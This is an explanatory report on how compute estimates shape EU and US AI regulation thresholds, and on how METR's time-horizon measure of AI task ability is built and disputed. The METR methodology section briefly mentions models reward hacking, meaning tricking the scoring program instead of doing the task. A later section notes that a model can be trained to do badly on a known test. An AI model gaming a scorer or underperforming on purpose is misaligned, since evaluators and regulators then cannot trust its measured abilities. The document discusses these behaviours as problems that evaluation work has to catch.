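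Those calculations use the same formulas as Epoch's. For the model at the top of the range, the Commission started from 370,000 chip-hours and assumed the chips achieved 50% of their peak speed. At 30%, the low end of what Epoch considers typical, the result would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The difference would hardly matter, since the Commission was looking for a round number and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a very versatile model can be general-purpose below 10^23.

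Compute also determines who is responsible for a modified model. According to the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company therefore needs a figure for the original model's training compute, and if the developer hasn't published one, an outside estimate is one way to get it.

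### What counts as training compute in the law

An annex to the guidelines clarifies several points that make compute totals hard to compare. Under its general rule, a provider assessing a model against the 10^25 threshold should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used after the main training run.

A developer that generates private synthetic data for training must count the compute used to generate all of it, including the data it discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. This rule covers the rejected answers from the post-training of Llama 3.1 405B. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft guidelines, had asked the Commission to drop the requirement, arguing that companies can't isolate the compute for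 the data they end up using. The Commission kept the requirement but exempted publicly available synthetic data.

Providers don't have to count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, or training a larger model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one. DistilBERT's total would therefore exclude the compute used to train BERT. This exemption could become a large gap, because a company could train a very large model for internal use, transfer much of its ability to a smaller one, and sell only the smaller one with a modest compute figure.

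Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, which differ by about 17%, would satisfy that standard. Providers must also report the total to two significant figures, which is more precision than a 30% margin can support.

Outsiders can rarely estimate training compute this precisely. Even an estimate that Epoch labels "Confident" may be off by a factor of 3, so a model it estimates at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25. Epoch's published totals may also omit compute used for synthetic data and post-training, which counts under the law. An Epoch estimate can therefore give the Commission a reason to ask a company about a model, but it can't establish that the company broke the law.

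### How many models are above the threshold

Kumar and Manning, at the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI, used Epoch's database of notable models to forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They fitted their model to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because entries are often added months late.

The forecast has three main steps. Kumar and Manning first project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1 times a year in their central case. That rate is a weighted average of 6.3 times, from Epoch's historical data, and 3.4 times, from the compute forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*. They give the lower rate three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. They then assign a share of the total to training released models: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide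 this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of training compute.

They ran this simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, including the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest model. The table gives their median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

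| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every actual count. This is weaker support than they suggest, because they had used the same years to set up the model. Their forecast for the end of 2024 is a somewhat better test, although they had already fixed the size of that year's largest model at its actual value. They forecast 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch had found 24.

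Epoch's count reached 30 in April 2025. Epoch attributed the whole increase to six models released in the previous two months, though revised estimates can also change the count by moving a model across the threshold. Six additions by mid-April is a pace of about 21 a year, which would have brought the total to 45 by December, matching the median forecast. But this projection uses only a few months of data, and developers often release several models close together.

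These totals differ from the number of models the EU regulates. They include some Chinese models that aren't on sale in Europe, image and video generators that may fall outside the rules, and models on the market before August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply. They also leave out modified models and any that Epoch's database has missed. Epoch has probably missed few models near the threshold, since its database includes any model that cost more than $1 million to train.

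Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covers models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, the median forecast stays between 14 and 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Under the fixed threshold, the median total rises by 22 models in 2025 and by 48 in 2028.

The difference comes from how developers divide their compute. As budgets grow, models across the whole size range get larger, so more of them exceed any fixed threshold. The number of models close in size to the largest depends on how evenly developers divide their compute, which has changed much less than the total amount. A threshold tied to the largest model would give regulators a steadier workload, but one very large training run could exempt several competitors' models from the rules without making them any safer.

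### The case for a higher threshold

Google rejected compute as a measure in 2023, but industry's position had softened by 2025. *Key concerns*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as the most practical measure for now and asks the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26. It argues that 10^25 covers a wider range of less capable models than lawmakers intended, and that any compute threshold can miss models that became capable with little compute. It also proposes letting companies use capability tests to show that their models should be exempt, but concedes that benchmarks provide little legal certainty so far because models master them so quickly.

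The proposal would at first have greatly reduced the number of models above the threshold. According to estimates that Kumar and Manning cite, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 in April 2025, but only two were above 10^26. They forecast that about as many models will be above 10^26 at the end of 2026 as were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and that the pattern will repeat in the next two years. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore delay the problem by about two years, after which the same argument for raising it would apply again.

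Heim and Koessler respond to the criticism that compute thresholds are blunt by treating them as a first filter. A threshold identifies models that deserve closer examination, and that examination determines which of them are dangerous. The Act partly works this way, since a provider can contest the classification. But the duties apply in the meantime, so a company with a fairly ordinary model has to meet them while it waits for a decision.

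The disagreement depends on whether risk comes from being ahead of other models or from what a model can do. The text of the Act supports industry's position, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model at 10^25 FLOP is now well behind the largest ones in compute. But the dangers the Act was written to address depend on what a model can do. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one. On that view, algorithmic progress would even justify lowering the threshold over time.

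Bas had anticipated both pressures in 2023, expecting better algorithms to push the threshold down and better understanding of existing models to push it up, as regulators learned which ones were harmless. Tracker data can show how quickly algorithms are improving and how many models a given threshold would cover, but not how much risk is acceptable. They therefore don't settle whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26.

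### The law since July 2026

When lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 to simplify it, they kept the presumption above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the provider's right to contest it, and the Commission's power to change it. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), its announcement of the June vote, described the changes as keeping the law's main provisions. The amendments postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Under the amended text, the Commission decides whether the codes of practice that companies use to show compliance are adequate.

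The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. It can now demand information, test models itself, order providers to withdraw them and impose fines. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of the year was 77 models above the threshold. Even if only half of those fell under the EU's rules, the unit would have about one model per staff member.

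On August 24, the AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules, sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies' answers can give the Commission compute figures that Epoch has had to estimate from outside. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. Comparing Epoch's count with that list would show where the two disagree, but the comparison would have to account for the list's exemptions and special designations.

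## How compute estimates entered American rules

Most American rules for advanced AI models that use a compute threshold set it at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. The number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order aimed to make AI systems safe while improving American innovation and leadership, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Companies developing a model above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. The weights are the numerical settings that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23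 FLOP.

The order also covered hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report it. Meta achieved about 40% of its hardware's theoretical speed when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, a cluster just large enough to report would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold for models.

These numbers were meant to be provisional. According to an article reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the secretary of commerce had to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, in consultation with the director of national intelligence and three other cabinet secretaries. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

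### Did the number come from Epoch?

No known draft, memo or participant's account supports the common claim that officials based the 10^26 threshold on Epoch's data, and the order gives neither a source nor a reason for the number. Journalists did use Epoch's chart of training compute to explain which models the order would cover, but officials had already chosen the threshold by then. This coverage is evidence that Epoch influenced how the public understood the threshold, but not that it influenced the choice.

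The claim is still plausible. Officials seem to have wanted a threshold just above the models that existed. In July 2023, the White House and seven AI companies had agreed on voluntary commitments for models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others then available. Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the next power of ten is 10^26. Anyone with Epoch's database could have arrived at the threshold this way.

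Officials could also have reached the 10^26 threshold without Epoch. OpenAI and Google knew how much compute they had used, and both were negotiating with the White House that summer. A rough guess would have been enough, too. Even an official who looked up Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 would probably have chosen the same threshold if the estimate had been half or twice as large, because the next power of ten would still have been 10^26.

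### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration used the number again a week before it left office, this time with a published explanation. The AI Diffusion Rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. It required a license to send abroad the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in 18 friendly places, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could receive the weights without a license if they stored them securely. The bureau would normally refuse licenses for companies from anywhere else. The rule also covered models trained abroad if their developers used chips subject to American export controls.

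The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives two reasons for the threshold. First, controlling models below it would achieve little, because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers also offered such models. Second, technical experts across the government agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

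The second reason is a prediction about capabilities, but the first depends on how much compute existing models had used. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, the threshold was roughly double the compute of the most advanced models of the time. The firm gives no source, but its statement fits Epoch's database, where the largest model from 2023 is listed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Since companies kept many of these totals secret, the bureau needed either outside estimates or confidential figures, which Order 14110 had given its department the means to demand.

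The bureau called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and cited "empirical evidence compiled by leading AI researchers," but didn't name the researchers in its explanation of the threshold. There it mentioned a disagreement over whether a developer with a fixed amount of compute should favor a larger model or more training data. OpenAI researchers had argued for larger models in 2020, and DeepMind researchers for more data in 2022, so the bureau was more likely referring to researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind than from Epoch. The bureau also said that better measures of capability might appear and that it would consider them.

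### A limit tied to open models

The rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An export license can do little to control a file already on the internet, and the bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. But if an open model was as good as a company's closed one, restricting the closed one would burden the company without keeping anything from an adversary.

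A note in the rule dealt with this by letting the limit rise. In effect, a closed model needed a license only if its training compute was above the larger of two numbers:

limit = the larger of 10^26 and C

Here C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. To find C, somebody had to identify that published model using, in the note's words, "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks," and then work out how much compute it would take to match it.

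Knowing how much compute the published model had used wouldn't settle the second step, because developers differ widely in efficiency. When the rule came out, the open models available included Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released another, DeepSeek-V3, which used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. That is less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet DeepSeek reported that its model matched or beat Llama on most benchmarks. C could be either number, depending on which developer's methods the calculation assumes.

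Perkins Coie reads the note to mean the minimum number of operations needed. On that reading, C would fall as algorithms improved, until somebody published a better open model. Suppose C started at 3 × 10^26 and the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, the rate in the best-known study of algorithmic progress. C would be about 1.1 × 10^26 after a year. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt at first but would have needed a license by the end of the year.

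The note also doesn't quite match the bureau's explanation that the exemption covers closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, because the note compares compute rather than capabilities. If C is 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be exempt under the note even if it outperformed every open model, and one trained with 4 × 10^26 would need a license even if it was worse than the best open model. Both results would be the opposite under the bureau's explanation.

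The rule assigned two government bodies, the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, to compare models. An exporter could classify its own model using their technical opinion or the bureau's published guidance, or it could ask the bureau to decide. Epoch had no formal role, but it already estimated undisclosed training compute by comparing benchmark scores across models, and officials would have needed to do something similar.

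C also mattered for modified models. A company could train an open model further and keep the result private without a license, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of C, whichever was higher. A quarter of C would have set the limit only once C passed 8 × 10^25.

The rule also counted operations differently from the European Commission's guidelines, which came out six months later. The rule included fine-tuning but left out the collection and curation of training data, while the guidelines include the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher official total in the EU than in the United States.

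### Chip quotas

Chip limits were the larger part of the Diffusion Rule, and they depended on forecasts as well as estimates of existing models. In countries that were neither in the friendly group nor under the strictest controls, which cover China and Russia among others, a data-center company that the bureau had vetted could install chips up to a quota in each country. The bureau set these quotas in total processing performance, which combines the number of chips with their speed. Perkins Coie equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. By that conversion, the quota rose from about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

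At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, 40,000 chips would take 72 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A separate exemption for small orders allowed each customer about 1,700 chips a year. That many chips would take more than four and a half years.

The bureau wrote that it had based the quotas on "extensive analysis" of how large a cluster the biggest models required and how fast such clusters would grow. It wanted to keep these companies about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the largest clusters. If it had underestimated growth, the companies would have fallen further behind than intended, so a different trend estimate could have changed the rule's effect.

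Epoch publishes data on these questions, but the bureau credits no one in its explanation of the quotas. The quota grows eightfold over two years, while training compute would grow sixteenfold at Epoch's rate of four times a year. Clusters should grow more slowly than training compute, which also rises when developers run their clusters for longer. An eightfold increase is consistent with Epoch's data, but probably also with several other forecasts, so it is not enough to identify the bureau's source.

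Nobody had to comply with the rule. Most of its requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes how the bureau announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. No open-weight model was known to have passed 10^26 operations when the rule came out, so the bureau never had to show how it would calculate C.

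### The same number in state law

By then the threshold had spread to the states. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm from their largest models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" at a cost of more than $100 million. The executive order had used the same number and phrase, which is good evidence that the bill took its threshold from the order. The evidence that the order drew on Epoch's work is much weaker.

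Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of academics for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Rishi Bommasani, the Stanford researcher who had told Epoch how much his colleagues rely on its work, was one of the report's lead writers.

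The California report found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. It described thresholds based on risk evaluations or on a model's observed effects as promising but hard to put into practice. It also urged lawmakers to provide a way to update the thresholds they chose.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of this advice. The law keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, so a total that covers only pre-training can be too low. Every developer with a model above the threshold must publish certain information about the model when releasing it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also adds a test of the developer's size, under which only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a detailed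 plan for managing catastrophic risks.

An outside compute estimate is therefore decisive in only a few cases. The law covers a developer that has trained even one model above 10^26, so a large company with several much bigger models is covered even if the estimates are far off. The estimate matters most for a company whose largest model is close to the threshold, and such a company will often have too little revenue for the heaviest duties to apply.

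SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider the thresholds used in federal law and international standards. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training or releasing a model, and that someone other than the developer can verify.

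Compute meets these criteria better than benchmark scores, which a developer gets only after at least part of the training. The preference for outside verification also gives trackers a possible role, although the law doesn't mention any of them. Epoch could show the department how many developers are near the threshold, but it would have more trouble proving that a particular developer had crossed it, since even its more reliable estimates can be off by a factor of three.

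New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if the training cost more than $5 million. The European guidelines, by contrast, don't count the larger model's compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since used the 10^26 figure in its own law.

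The 10^26 threshold has outlasted both the order that introduced it and the export rule that gave reasons for it. Those reasons were specific to early 2025, when every model known to be on the market was below the threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed it by the end of 2026.

### The federal framework of 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would test advanced models before release. The criteria for choosing which models to test aren't public. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that officials had finished the framework but didn't plan to publish it.

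One detail that did get out is that the framework excludes open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials previewed the framework to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on August 4, and said they were considering whether to add open models. The Diffusion Rule drew the same line between open and closed models, but it also published a compute threshold, so outsiders could argue about the number and estimate which models it covered. They can't do that with the new framework. Officials may be choosing models by compute, test results or a list of companies, and there is no way to tell whether tracker data plays any part.

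### Compute or measured capability

The argument against compute thresholds is that lawmakers care about what a model can do, and compute is an increasingly poor guide to that. Efficient training, as with DeepSeek-V3, and the extra compute that reasoning models use after training both weaken the link between training compute and capability. A threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently and burden a harmless one that took more compute to train. The alternative is to test models and regulate those that reach a certain level on general benchmarks or on tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

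Heim and Koessler's main reply is that a developer decides how much compute to use before it starts training, so a regulator can know in advance which models deserve attention. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and by then the developer may already be using it internally and thieves may already be trying to steal its weights. Developers can forecast benchmark scores, but a legal duty based on their own forecasts would be hard to enforce. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption. But Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, not to determine which safeguards a model needs.

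They also argue that outsiders can verify compute, but this depends on who the outsiders are. A regulator with access to a company's records or its cloud provider's bills can check the total fairly well. Epoch usually has neither, and its estimates for secretive companies have very wide margins. Once a model is on sale, the advantage is reversed, because anyone can run a benchmark on it but only the developer and its suppliers know what went into its training. (A company can still train a model to do badly on a known test, so even public scores need some care.)

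It therefore makes sense to use compute before release and test results afterward, and the two approaches conflict less than the debate suggests. European law already combines them to some extent, since benchmark scores can help exempt a model above the compute threshold and the Commission can designate one below it. California's SB 53 has neither option, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations stays outside the law however dangerous it turns out to be, unless the legislature changes the definition.

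## METR's time horizon: how it is measured, who relies on it and what is disputed

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure ability directly in a familiar unit, human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person.

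### From timed tasks to one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Sixty-six of the tasks take 30 seconds or less, and METR wrote them so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

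To find out how long the tasks take, METR timed paid professionals who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR uses only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. (For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) For 21 tasks without human times, it used its researchers' estimates.

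METR then gives each model a set of software tools and has it attempt every task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. A program scores each attempt as a success or failure, and the pass mark is roughly what a competent human achieves. Staff also look for reward hacking, where a model tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct the affected scores.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to this decline:

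chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's results, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 77% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 23% of attempts at four-hour tasks. Those rates are equally far from 50%, so the curve crosses 50% at one hour, halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. For these results, β is 0.87. Solving for t at an 80% chance of success gives 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. At 99%, the curve gives 18 seconds.

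Kwa and colleagues found a gap of about that size in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, although both doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes this gap. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its success rate would have a half-life, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The wider gap METR found makes sense if some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length.

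A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% time horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing each task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

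Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's two lead authors, listed common misreadings and limitations of the method in a note that METR published nine months later. He wrote that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate, because two numbers describe the whole curve. In the example above, suppose the model improves to 40% on four-hour tasks and stays at 77% on 15-minute ones. Its 50% horizon doubles to two hours, but its 80% horizon falls from 12 minutes to 11, even though the model hasn't become worse at anything. Kwa also thinks a 99% horizon can't be measured yet. Measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and if even 2% of them were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

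### How fast the horizon has grown

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). METR is more confident in this rate than in the horizon of any one model. If its tasks are unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon will be too low, but the rate of growth will be about right.

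METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or opportunities for reward hacking. This brought the total to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated growth rate since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old values for the earliest models, but the estimate of recent growth increased.

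| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two versions cover mostly the same models, so much of the difference comes from the tasks. With the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. An apparent acceleration in AI can therefore come partly from the choice of tasks.

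Both versions still show faster growth in recent years. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the January release, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of compute spending. That slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when press reports of METR's latest update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year.

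The next table gives 50% horizons from Time Horizon 1.1. All but the last are METR's values from January. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported the last in March.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
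| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so its current values for the first five may differ slightly. The intervals matter more than these differences. METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling tasks and runs from its data thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

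### Running out of long tasks

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could do nearly every task METR gave it. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it had few left. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, described the situation with the words "We've just lost our yardstick." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the revised suite had only 31 tasks longer than that.

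In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its best-known chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. After that, readers couldn't use the chart to tell the strongest models apart, which is what many of them wanted it for.

Writing longer tasks and timing people on them are both expensive. If four people each spend a 40-hour week on one task, 30 such tasks take 4,800 hours, nearly twice as many as the whole original study. Many of those hours would yield no usable completion time, since people succeeded in only 286 of the original study's 558 attempts at tasks that take a minute or more.

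METR's update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the range with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is secondhand, and the intervals were already wide at 12 hours, so "about a week" is best read as a rough estimate.

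The update also covers work that a program can't score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tests of such work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's own line of work, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tests bear on whether AI could take over AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued against forecasts of very rapid change, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

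(Both articles state that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is closer to the Time Horizon 1.1 figure for models since 2023.)

### Who has used the figure

METR presented the trend to the US government before publishing the paper. In March 2025, when the government was collecting public comments for its AI Action Plan, METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) reported that the time horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, to over 30 minutes. METR extrapolated that AI systems would handle month-long tasks within another five years.

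The arithmetic is right, since getting from 30 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 8.4 doublings, or just under five years at one doubling every 207 days. But the comment described AI as handling such tasks "at or above the level of human experts," and left out that the measure covers mainly software tasks and that the headline figure is for a 50% success rate. The paper makes the same prediction only for software, and only if the results carry over to real work.

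METR used the trend to argue that the government should lead the creation of formal standards for how developers measure dangerous capabilities, including the ability to work alone on long tasks. It also argued that officials should consider requiring reports on training runs above a certain scale. In the comment, METR gave the officials drafting the plan an extrapolation of its own figure, but this isn't evidence that they acted on it. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't set any threshold in task length.

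Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the chart helped to start the campaign for slowing down AI development before the idea became front-page news in the summer of 2026. They name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates. This claim of influence is more specific than the quip about the stock market because it connects the chart to positions that particular people took. Showing that the chart changed their minds would still require an account from Bengio or Sanders.

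Forecasters extrapolate the trend, as the AI Futures Project does in its models. Such forecasts can quickly go wrong, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, she used the trend to predict that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, was already 12 hours. Although she didn't take that estimate literally, she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

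### How long do the tasks really take?

Every horizon is based on how long tasks take people, which varies greatly depending on who does them. METR had contractors and its own staff fix the same problems in its internal software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. Somebody who knows the code might take between 7 and 24 minutes.

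METR's decision to ignore people's failed attempts also affects the result. If slower people tend to give up, the average of the successful times is too short. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because most of these changes affect strong and weak models alike.

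An error that varies with task length is more serious because it can change the trend. METR found one when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large software projects. The horizon on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. METR found that these estimates were too low, especially for the easiest problems, which lowers the horizons of weaker models and makes growth look steeper.

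The long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 may have a similar problem. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest take. Kwa argues that errors of this kind would hardly change the long-run doubling time because the tasks vary so much in length. But he also passes on his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that such errors could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

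A rough calculation supports them both. According to METR's January values, the longest horizon grew from two hours for o3 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 about seven months later, doubling about every five months. If overestimated task lengths had doubled the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 and left o3's unchanged, the true doubling time over that period would be about a year and a half. The same error would barely change the doubling time over the six years since GPT-2. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, which outsiders can't check without more data from METR.

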